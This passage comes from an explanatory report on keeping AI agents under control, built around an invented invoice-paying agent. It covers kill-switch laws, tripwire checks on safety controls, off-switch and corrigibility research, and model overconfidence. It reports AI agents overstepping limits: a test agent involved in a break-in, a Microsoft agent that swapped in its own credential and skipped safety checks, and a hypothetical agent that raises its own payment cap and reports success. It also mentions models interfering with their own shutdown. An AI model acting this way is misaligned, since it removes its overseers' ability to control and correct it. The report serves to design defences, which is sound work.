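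The government later reversed the order, but Lawfare connects it to growing European concern about dependence on American services. The EU has proposed grading cloud and AI services by their protection from foreign interference and requiring government agencies to use services with the right grade for sensitive work. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, warned that building switches into chips would raise American chipmakers' costs and make customers fear that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing.

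The Commerce Department used existing export law in June, so this power would remain even without a kill-switch law. A law with narrow triggers and a duty to choose the least disruptive measure might limit the power, but that would depend heavily on the wording and on the courts.

Misuse of a kill switch is easier to handle inside a company. The invoice company could allow many employees to stop the agent but only a few to restart it. A malicious employee could then delay some bills but couldn't restart a faulty agent. OpenAI is similarly writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

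### What governments ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not paying a company's invoices.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

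Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require that a general-purpose model be withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, according to The Next Web. A withdrawal or recall would probably be too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among several recent proposals, along with a US Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Tom Kean. An executive order mainly directs a state's own agencies, so companies would probably have no new duty to build a switch until further rules or legislation followed.

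The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Their operators would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

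The Department of Homeland Security could order such measures if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended AI conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out, preserve its records and confirm that it had complied, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

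On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. A broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In late November, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was still proposing changes to how it would override state laws.

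WLRN also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced on 9 September and which is aimed more directly at agents. It would have the US standards institute develop ways to discover and control agents, along with guidelines for organisations on tracking them and monitoring their actions. An organisation needs to know which agents it is running before it can stop every copy of one.

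Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to the break-in. It covers systems that companies offer to outside users and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

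## How does an alarm on the safety controls themselves work?

A payment cap or a kill switch protects a company only while it works as people believe it does. An update may disconnect a monitor, or an agent may edit a setting that blocked it. The simplest tripwire compares each control with a trusted record of how it should be set up. A control can stop working even when its setup hasn't changed, so a good tripwire also tests each control.

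### What to watch

For the invented company, the list would include at least these items:

| What to watch | At the invented company | A change that should raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The gate's table of allowed actions | "Ask" becomes "allow" for new suppliers |
| Thresholds | The limits file | $5,000 becomes $50,000 |
| Exception lists | Approved suppliers and their accounts | An account appears that nobody approved |
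| Monitors | The program that looks for overpayments | It stops receiving payment records |
| Tests | Checks that run before each new version of the gate | Somebody deletes or loosens one |
| Credentials | What the bank key allows | The key gains the power to add payees |
| Logs | The gate's record of its decisions | Entries disappear or stop arriving |
| Alert route | The on-call list and the phone service | Somebody mutes an alert or changes a number |

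*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can reach AI agents, also lists the model and its standing instructions among the parts whose compromise undermines the whole system. The company should therefore record which version of the model it approved.

Some items that need monitoring are easy to overlook. Anthropic says Claude Code's reviewer reads the same project instruction file as the agent, so one edit can influence both. Microsoft found a similar gap in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. An outside tool server could broaden what it offered after approval, and the protocol connecting it to the agent had no way to detect this. A company can save a tool's description when it approves the tool and check later for changes, but this won't catch a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same.

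### Comparing a file with a trusted record

*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a free program that does this comparison for ordinary computer files. Kim and Spafford wrote the program at Purdue University in 1992, after a series of internet break-ins left administrators struggling to find everything the intruders had altered.

Tripwire relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, like the digest that ties an approval to one exact payment. If the function is good and the fingerprint is long enough, it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same fingerprint. When Kim and Spafford took fingerprints of 254,686 files, many files shared a 16-bit fingerprint, since only 65,536 such values exist, but no two shared a 128-bit one.

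The invented company could protect its limits file like this:

1. A finance manager confirms that the file contains the right limits. A checking program on another machine calculates the fingerprint, which might begin with 7c1e, and saves it where neither the agent nor its server can write.
2. Every minute, the program reads the file and calculates the fingerprint again.
3. One day $5,000 becomes $50,000. The file is only one character longer, but its fingerprint now begins with b930.
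4. The program phones the on-call employee through a service that doesn't depend on the agent's server or the company's email.

A fingerprint shows that a file has changed, but not how. The limits file is tiny, so the company should also keep a full copy of the approved version for comparison.

Anyone who can replace the saved fingerprint can defeat the scheme, so Kim and Spafford advised administrators to keep it and the checking program on read-only media. The fingerprint must also be taken from a correct file. If the file already contained $50,000 when the manager approved it, the tripwire would protect the wrong limit.

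Kim and Spafford suggested running Tripwire on a schedule, for example daily. The invoice agent could make 2,880 payments in a day. If the check ran every minute, the agent could make two payments under the higher limit before the alarm, totaling up to $100,000. The hourly cap of $50,000 would halve that if it wasn't in the same file and didn't change at the same time.

### What Tripwire caught

Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, gathered reports from people who used the program. In at least seven cases, it had alerted administrators to intruders tampering with their systems. Many more alarms had an innocent explanation. Administrators found hundreds of altered programs, then learned that a colleague with the right access had changed them without telling anyone. These alarms were still useful, and they would be at the invented company too, where a colleague's forgotten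 change to a limit could be as expensive as a malicious one.

These reports don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many break-ins Tripwire missed at the several thousand sites that used it. During a wave of attacks in early 1994, Spafford asked publicly whether any site running Tripwire had been a victim, and no administrator reported a break-in. He and Kim thought the more likely explanation was that their users were unusually careful, and they didn't treat the lack of reports as proof that the program worked. Some users may also have taken their fingerprints from machines that intruders had already altered, as happened in at least one case.

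There is even less evidence for AI agents, and nobody appears to have published a test of how many changes to an agent's safety controls a tripwire catches. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's reviewer, but that figure covers overeager actions of all kinds, not tampering specifically.

A fingerprint comparison will almost never miss a change to a file it checks. Nobody has measured how often a control weakens in some other way, for example through a change to a file that was never on the list of files to check.

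### Protecting the rules, the log and the gate

A check every minute finds a change only after it has taken effect. **Signed rules** can prevent it from taking effect. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone can verify with the matching public key. If the finance department keeps the private key on a device the agent can't reach, the gate can reject any limits file without a valid signature. The signed file should include a version number so that the gate can also reject last year's signed limits.

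*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes this kind of separation for agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. The people who write the rules sign them with keys that the enforcing program never holds. That program can apply the rules but not change them, and a separate system checks the program's records.

A signature doesn't show that a new limit is sensible. With **two-person approval**, one employee proposes the change and another must approve it before the software signs the file. The second employee should see the exact difference, "5,000 → 50,000", rather than a summary such as "updated payment settings". People are poor at catching dangerous commands in a long series of prompts, so this approval should be rare enough to get their attention. Nobody seems to have measured how often a second approver would catch a bad limit.

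Some products already treat changes to their own settings differently from other edits. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to certain protected paths, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to skip permission checks. Anthropic also says settings files inside a project can't start a session in automatic mode or in the mode that skips those checks. These protections are weaker than two-person approval, because a single user can still authorise the change.

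Logs need protection because investigators rely on them after everything else has failed. An **append-only log** accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The company can also link the entries in a chain, so that each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), entry n )

Here H is the hash function, h(n) is the fingerprint stored with entry n, and h(n−1) is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry. Suppose entry 1 records a $400 payment, entry 2 a refused $6,000 payment, and entry 3 a change to the limits file. If someone later alters entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does entry 3's, which was calculated from entry 2's.

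The company can't tell from the chain alone whether the newest entries are missing or somebody has replaced the whole log, so it should send the latest fingerprint to a separate machine every minute. The log will also be wrong if the program that writes it records events incorrectly.

**Hardware attestation** can check the gate's own software. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key protected by the chip. A verifier on another machine compares this fingerprint with the approved one. The company could have the bank key released to the gate only if the two match.

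Each attestation exchange takes at least 200 milliseconds, according to Sharma, so in his hospital example the design performs one every minute and uses a quicker local check in between. An agent could therefore act on outdated rules for up to 59 seconds. In that time, the invoice agent would make at most two payments, but the hospital system would take about 8,200 actions. If the gate can't reach the verifier for more than a minute, it refuses everything. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker who could cut the connection could halt every agent this way.

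Sharma checked a small mathematical model of the design, with 324 distinct states, but reports no measurements on real hardware. Even if the design works as intended, attestation shows only which software is running, so approved software with a badly chosen limit would pass.

### When nothing has changed but the control has stopped working

An alert can fail to reach anyone even when every fingerprint matches. Anthropic gives an example in its guide to hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments. On a Mac, a hook can notify the user when the agent needs attention. If the program that displays the notification lacks permission to do so, the command fails silently and the user never sees an alert, even though the hook's settings are correct and unchanged. Anthropic advises sending a test notification to check that it appears.

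A broken check can also let actions through. A hook can block an action in Claude Code, but if the hook crashes, the action goes ahead and an error notice appears in the session's transcript. When the automatic reviewer runs on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code does the opposite and denies any action for which the server returns no verdict. Someone who knew only about the reviewer might wrongly assume that a crashed hook blocks the action too.

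Microsoft describes a more serious failure. One of its agents had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed after only three checks. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody had altered the checks. A gate that required five fresh results would have blocked the shutdown.

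Scheduled test violations can reveal failures like these. Every hour, the invented company could submit a $6,000 payment to another account of its own, through the same route that the agent uses. If the gate failed, the money would stay within the company. Four things should happen:

- The gate refuses the payment.
- The refusal appears in the log.
- The monitor reports it.
- A test alert reaches the on-call phone.

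A timer on another machine waits for all four results. If one is missing, it contacts a different person by a different route, so the alarm works even when the usual phone service is down. The company can test its file checks in the same way, by changing a dummy limits file on the watch list.

The gate should treat the test like a real payment, or the result would be weak evidence of how it handles real ones. Each route to the bank also needs its own test. Microsoft recently closed a gap in which its controls blocked an action through one tool but not through another channel, so a test of the first tool alone would have passed.

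Claude Code's documentation includes a similar test of the reviewer. The user has the agent make a harmless web request, then searches a log to see whether the reviewer received it. A missing entry doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because Anthropic's servers may have done the review instead, so the user has to check that too.

A test also can't cover an agent that nobody connected to the monitor. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning wasn't running on the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To catch such omissions, a company can compare the agents running on its servers with those that have sent data to the monitor in the past minute. The comparison would also flag deliberate exemptions, which somebody should have to renew. Likewise, when staff mute an alarm for maintenance, it should turn back on automatically.

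The name "Tripwire" came from a related idea. Kim and Spafford suggested planting files with tempting names and useless contents, and raising an alarm if anyone opened them. By 1994 they hadn't heard of anyone using this successfully. The technique may suit AI agents better, because the PocketOS agent caused its damage with a token it had come across while working. A fake bank key that triggers an alarm when anything tries to use it could give early warning that an agent is using keys it finds, if the agent found the fake before a real one.

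### An agent that edits the code containing its limits

Suppose the company also asks the invoice agent to maintain the payment software, and the limits file is part of that codebase. The gate blocks a genuine invoice for $6,200. An employee tells the agent to fix the failed payment, so it raises the limit to $50,000, confirms that the payment now works and reports success. The agent does this because it is wrongly confident that the employee authorised the change, not because it is trying to escape control.

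*Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a commentary from Stanford Law School, argues that an agent can undermine a kill switch without intending to, if the switch gets in the way of its objective. The commentary criticises a set of standards from the University of California, Berkeley, for recommending shutdown mechanisms without explaining how they would survive such an agent. It recommends checking actions before they take effect and comparing what the agent intends to do with what it has permission to do. The author is promoting his own catalogue of 48 controls and offers no test of them, but the criticism applies to any limit that an agent can edit while doing its job.

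Anthropic's rule against an agent changing its own permission settings may not help here. Claude Code's reviewer normally doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so it might never see the change to the company's payment limit. If it did, it would still have to classify that limit as a permission setting.

A more reliable solution is to move the limits out of the agent's reach. Microsoft's first design ran the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine. In an early test, the agent replaced the credential the harness had given it with one it had obtained itself. Microsoft concluded that adding checks on the same machine wouldn't solve the problem, because "the code being governed can interfere with the machinery governing it".

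Microsoft now runs the agent's code and tools in a small virtual machine, where the agent can install software and change files freely. The rules and the system that issues credentials are outside the virtual machine, and so is the boundary that decides which destinations its network traffic can reach. The agent's tools receive a placeholder instead of a real credential, and a separate program swaps in the real one as the request goes out. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination.

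Microsoft is describing its own product and gives no figures on how often the old or new design failed. The argument doesn't depend on such figures, because an agent that can't write to the limits file can't raise the limit by mistake, even if it is sure that somebody wants it to.

The invoice company could do the same with its limits, the gate's code and the tests of the gate. Moving only the limits file wouldn't be enough if the agent could still edit the program that enforces the limits. The gate should also hold the bank key, so that any payment software the agent writes still has to go through it. The agent could propose a higher limit in writing, but two employees would have to approve it.

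Separation also reduces false alarms. If the agent makes 40 edits on each of 250 working days, an alarm on the whole codebase would go off 10,000 times a year. An alarm on limits kept in a separate place might go off four times. Kim and Spafford warned that reports cluttered with unimportant changes make it easier to miss an important one. They preferred choosing carefully what to report to filtering the reports afterwards, because a filter might remove something that mattered.

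Even those four changes needn't cause false alarms. When two employees approve a new limit, the same step can update the trusted fingerprint, so the alarm fires only for changes without a matching approval. For several months in 1992, Kim and Spafford resisted adding a feature that let administrators update individual fingerprints, because they feared that making updates too easy would make people careless. Users later described it as one of the most important features. The compromise is to update fingerprints automatically, but only after people approve the change.

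### What the alarm should trigger

Tripwire only reported file changes. Kim and Spafford discussed another program that automatically locked any file that had changed. They warned that this response could go off by accident or do the wrong thing, and that an attacker could trigger it to disrupt the system.

These dangers remain, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads a report. For the invoice agent, a sensible response would have three parts:

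- **Freeze permissions.** Nobody can add a rule, an exception or a credential until the company has investigated.
- **Fail closed.** The gate refuses all payments while the company can't be sure which limits it is using.
- **Call a person.** The on-call employee receives the old and new versions of the file, the time of the change and the account that made it.

The first two should happen automatically, because a pause does little harm when bills can wait. An agent that controls cooling would need a simple backup to take over instead. The response can also be milder when the evidence supports that. For example, if the gate has already rejected an unsigned limits file and is still using the approved one, payments can probably continue while someone investigates.

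Restoring the old file automatically is riskier because it could undo an urgent correction, such as a lower limit that an employee set during a fraud. It could also leave whatever changed the file free to change it again. The Stanford commentary recommends reversing changes and isolating the agent after an interruption, which makes sense once someone understands what happened.

The agent must not be able to clear the alarm. The employee who made the change should not be able to clear it alone either, because they will probably be sure the change was harmless.

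## Can an agent that is sure of itself be relied on to ask or to stop?

An agent that is sure of itself can't be relied on to ask or to stop. If it overrates its own judgement, it has little reason to ask, and tests from 2025 and 2026 found that language models overrate their own work by wide margins. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a check, though its doubts can still be a useful extra warning.

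### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a reason to leave its own off switch alone. In their model, the agent's aim is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly how good its planned action would be for them. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
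- propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the agent off

Let u be the true value of the action to the person. The agent knows only how likely each value of u is. The person knows u and allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over the possibilities. If the agent doesn't ask, the best it can do is act when the average value is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[u], 0). The gain from deferring to the person is therefore

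E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This is never negative, because a person who always judges correctly stops the bad actions and no others.

Suppose the invented company's agent is about to pay a bill that may be a duplicate. Paying is worth +10 if the bill is genuine and −20 if it isn't. The probability that it is genuine is 0.6. The table compares an agent that knows this probability with one that wrongly believes it is 0.99.

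| | Agent believes 0.6 (correct) | Agent believes 0.99 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of paying at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Expected value of switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of asking | 6 | 9.9 |
| Gain from asking | 6 | 0.2 |

Now suppose that asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, because it delays the payment and takes an employee's time. The correct agent still asks, and its average payoff is 5.5, compared with −2 for the mistaken agent, which pays at once. With these payoffs, an agent stops asking once it is more than 97.5% sure that the bill is genuine.

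The belief that makes the payment risky also makes asking look pointless to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making every agent very unsure of itself is a poor remedy, because an agent that doubts everything gets little done.

The result also depends on the person's decision being the agent's only source of further information. If the agent could learn more in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

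### What if the person makes mistakes?

The strongest assumption in the game is that the person judges correctly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If an employee allowed every genuine payment but stopped only 13.6% of the wrong ones, asking would be worth 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9, which is better than paying at once but worse than doing nothing. Asking would be better than doing nothing only if the employee stopped more than a quarter of the wrong payments.

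People can also refuse good actions. If the employee stops every wrong payment but mistakenly refuses 5% of the genuine ones, asking is still worth 5.7. But an agent that is 99% sure the invoice is genuine expects about 9.4 from asking and 9.7 from paying, so it pays without asking even if asking is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An overconfident invoice agent would apply similar reasoning to an accountant. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model and finds that when the person's judgement is imperfect, an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the person wants.

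*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience can be useful. An agent that infers what a person wants from their orders, and acts on that, can do better than one that follows every order literally, if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the agent's model of the person is right.

The advantage can vanish if the agent's model leaves out something the person cares about. The agent then obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, the invoice agent may know about prices and due dates but not that the company is in a legal dispute with a supplier. The agent would then think an order not to pay that supplier was a mistake. Including irrelevant considerations in the model is safer than leaving out relevant ones, because it makes the agent more obedient.

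Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and counts how often its model would have led it to the same action. If the orders and the model's choices often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it wasn't. Until such models are reliable, the researchers want agents to err on the side of obedience.

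### What if the agent has the wrong goal?

An agent can be wrong about what counts as good, as well as about the facts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown order.

In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value applies and gives the agent an order. The agent has the right formula for scoring outcomes nine times in ten, but one time in ten the formula has a minus sign where it should have a plus, so a loss of 50 looks like a gain of 54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it expects at least 2 from it. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it scores shutting down as 0.

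The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average score by 2.5, more than all the other games together can raise it. But if the programmers make shutdown automatic, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's scoring, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the agent does something else. The person then gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, so the game is worth 0.9 on average.

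The automatic shutdown fails again if the agent can find a route on which the button doesn't work. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because even an agent that works properly would then prefer shutting down to doing its job. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on everything the agent believes and values. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small for much the same reason.

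*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general proof for situations in which an agent can be switched off but can also tamper with its own reward. No agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five of the usual conditions for accepting correction in every such situation. The paper proposes keeping safety objectives separate and ranking them above the task. That could help, but the agent would still have to recognise when a safety objective applies, and a confidently wrong agent may not.

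The *AGI Safety Literature Review* says Milli and Carey disagree over whether this behaviour is "a feature" or "a bug". Their disagreement makes little difference to a company choosing controls now, since both sides think agents with imperfect models should be easy to overrule.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

Being stopped repeatedly can also change what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

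"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour that isn't part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, has this property because it updates its estimates using the best next action, even if a person forced a different one. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually took, so it needs a small change.

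The proofs assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward, which Carey questions. They also concern agents that learn while they work. If the invoice agent's model doesn't change between payments, it learns nothing from being stopped, although its developer might later train a new model on records of those stops.

In some tests, language models have interfered with their own shutdown, and researchers dispute what that behaviour means.

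### How well does a model's confidence match its results?

Language models aren't built to solve the off-switch game, but there is some evidence that they make similar calculations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

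The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. None of the models fully lost its overconfidence.

The researchers also gave ten models 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

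Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent had written a solution, a second agent running on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. On average, the estimates were two to three and a half times the true rate:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
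|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a model's confidence is too high on average, the error could be easy to fix. For example, if its estimates are always twice its true success rate, a company can halve them. This is a problem of calibration, meaning whether tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. An escalation gate also needs discrimination, the ability to give failures lower scores than successes. Researchers usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

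In Kaddour and colleagues' test, discrimination after the work was finished was only 0.51 to 0.58. Adjusting GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit its record almost eliminated the calibration error, but such an adjustment doesn't help a gate separate good work from bad.

Asking for estimates during the work didn't help much either. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much when the work succeeded as when it failed. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For Claude and Gemini, they fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, which is useful for a gate, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance.

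Both studies tested only programming tasks, and stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures won't carry over to paying invoices. But better models may not solve the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Its overall reliability score combines how well an agent predicts its own failures, how consistent it is and how well it copes with disruption.

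Good estimates are harder to produce for long tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that tools add their own sources of error and that many steps make it harder to see where a run went wrong. Each run is also expensive to carry out and grade, so there are fewer examples to learn from.

### What would a confidence gate let through?

A confidence gate lets the agent act if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the decision to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a rule by its coverage, the share of cases the model handles alone, and its risk, the share of those cases it gets wrong. Raising the threshold always lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

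Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. If the invoice agent's errors followed the same pattern, which nobody has tested, a gate with a threshold of 0.7 would let about six in ten wrong payments through without human approval.

Sending a person the tenth of payments the agent is least confident about would not help much more. With discrimination of 0.58, that tenth would contain about 16% of the wrong payments, compared with 10% for a tenth chosen at random. This assumes that wrong payments are rare and that the confidence scores for right and wrong payments follow bell curves of equal width.

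Agreement between models is little reassurance that they are right. When the three models predicted success or failure before starting work, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Under the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

Training can make an agent's confidence a better guide to whether it will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to estimate at each step whether it would eventually complete its task. In a simulated household, the typical gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. On recordings of simulated shopping, its score for telling successes from failures rose from 0.46 to 0.85. By the same bell-curve calculation, a score of 0.85 would put about 57%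 of the wrong payments in the least confident tenth. Checking only that tenth would be useful but would still miss more than four in ten wrong payments.

The trained model got better mainly at recognising which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An invoice agent trained this way might learn that blurry scans often cause errors, but not notice that it had misread an amount on a particular invoice.

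A confidence score can also be far too low. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, the score for software that configures an agent averaged 0.0014 over 240 runs, although 58% to 64% of the runs succeeded. The score could never be high because it was spread over so many options. A gate that treated the score as the chance of success would have sent almost every run to a person, causing approval fatigue.

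Some designs use confidence more carefully. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant that prepares price quotes for business customers. The assistant sends uncertain cases first to a slower model and then to a person. The thresholds come from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, adjusted against known results, rather than from its stated confidence. Ordinary code handles all the figures, so the model can't alter a price, however confident it is.

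### What can the agent's cooperation add?

An agent that asks when in doubt can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice whose wording has changed. If it also stops when asked, staff can change a routine job without using the kill switch.

The invoice company can use this help safely if it lets the agent's level of confidence add checks but never remove them. If the agent is unsure about a $400 payment, the gate holds it for a person, even though the payment is well within the limits. The gate still blocks a $6,000 payment when the agent is 99.9% sure about it. Whether a person is involved then depends mainly on the amount, the payee and whether the company could get the money back.

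In the off-switch example, a gate that always makes the agent ask is worth 5.5 to the company whatever the agent believes, as long as the person judges well. Letting the agent choose whether to ask is worth the same when its beliefs are accurate, but −2 when it is wrongly sure.

Relying on the agent's confidence also risks a common-cause failure. If the agent misreads an amount, that mistake causes both the wrong payment and the agent's confidence in it. If asked to check its work, the agent may just repeat the mistake.

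## How have chemical plants, trading firms and aircraft handled the same problem?

Refineries, trading firms and aircraft all depend on automatic systems that can act on bad information without giving any warning. The usual protection is a simpler mechanism that checks the result independently of the main system. Most of the accidents below happened where that mechanism was missing or used the same faulty information as the system it was meant to check.

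### A second control system for the plant

A chemical plant usually has two sets of automatic controls. The basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute, for example by adjusting a valve to keep a tank 60% full. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, computer and valves, and it rarely acts. If the tank reaches 90%, for example, it shuts the inlet.

The International Electrotechnical Commission sets the rules for these safety systems in a standard called IEC 61511. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required plants to keep the safety system independent of the ordinary control system, unless the control system also met the standard.

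Suppose both systems read the same level sensor, and it sticks at 60%. The control system keeps filling the tank because the level looks normal. The safety system receives the same reading and leaves the inlet open, so the tank overflows even though both computers are working correctly. The standard allows a shared device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide for plant owners, gives other reasons for separation. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them make those changes without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to test and harder to reach from a hacked control system.

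Complete separation is becoming less common. Many plants now connect the two systems to one network, and some let engineers program both from one workstation. A few run both on the same computer. The 61508 Association accepts that these designs can be safe, and independent certifiers check them. But it warns that security risks grow with integration and that the same engineers may design and change both systems. Separate computers give less protection against a misunderstanding if one person programs both.

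IEC's rules for stopping are also useful for designing a kill switch:

- After the safety system has shut something down, it normally stays down until somebody resets it.
- A manual stop, such as a push button, normally works the valves without going through the safety computer.
- Designers must define a safe state for each protective function. They must also look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to one flare at the same time.
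- Designers must set a maximum rate of false shutdowns.

A problem like the flare's could also occur in an office. If the invented company stopped ten agents at once and each handed its unfinished work to the same employee, the employee couldn't keep up, even though each stop would be safe by itself.

The standard also limits how much a plant can rely on ordinary control systems. If a control system falls outside the standard, the plant can credit it with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, according to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016). By analogy, a company shouldn't drop its payment gate just because its agent has behaved well for a year.

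### Switching the protection off for an afternoon

Technicians sometimes have to disable part of a safety system to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. Engineers call this a bypass. It is risky because the plant still looks normal, so people may not notice the protection is missing until they need it.

The first edition of IEC 61511 required a key lock or password on bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure to alert the operator. The second edition added a time limit and compensating measures, which are temporary protections that replace the bypassed one. The current clauses, as quoted by the trade website Instrumentation Tools, require a hazard analysis before the bypass to show that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Somebody must authorise the bypass, and a log must record its status. Alarms and the manual stop must keep working.

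A technician might take the tank's 90% sensor out of service for two hours while a colleague watches a separate gauge, ready to press the stop button. If the repair takes longer, they have to shut the inlet or get a new approval.

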